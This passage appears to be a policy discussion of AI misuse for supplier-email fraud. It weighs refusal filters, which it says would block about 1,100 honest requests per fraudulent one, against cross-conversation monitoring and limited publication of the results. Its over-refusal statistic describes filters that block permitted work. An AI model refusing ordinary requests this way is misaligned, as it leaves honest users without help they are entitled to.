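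Suppose a model gets ten million requests for help with supplier emails, and 100 of them come from fraudsters. A filter that catches 90 percent of the fraudulent requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the honest ones would stop 90 fraudulent requests and about 100,000 honest ones. No company would keep a filter for long if it blocked more than 1,100 honest requests for each fraudulent one.

A simple limit on the number of emails wouldn't work well either. The fraudster who makes 1,600 attempts a year contacts only six or seven companies per working day, about as many as a busy bookkeeper. Developers could identify the fraudster from patterns across conversations, such as an account that claims to represent a different supplier every day. To detect cyber abuse, OpenAI already gives its monitoring systems more context for users it considers high-risk. Similar monitoring for fraud would interrupt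 fewer honest people than refusing individual emails, but developers would have to examine more of what their users write.

Publishing the results could also help criminals, because a report that a model makes a particular scam 16 times cheaper could draw them to that scam. Developers could give regulators and outside reviewers the full figures, and publish only how they measured the saving and whether it passed the threshold.
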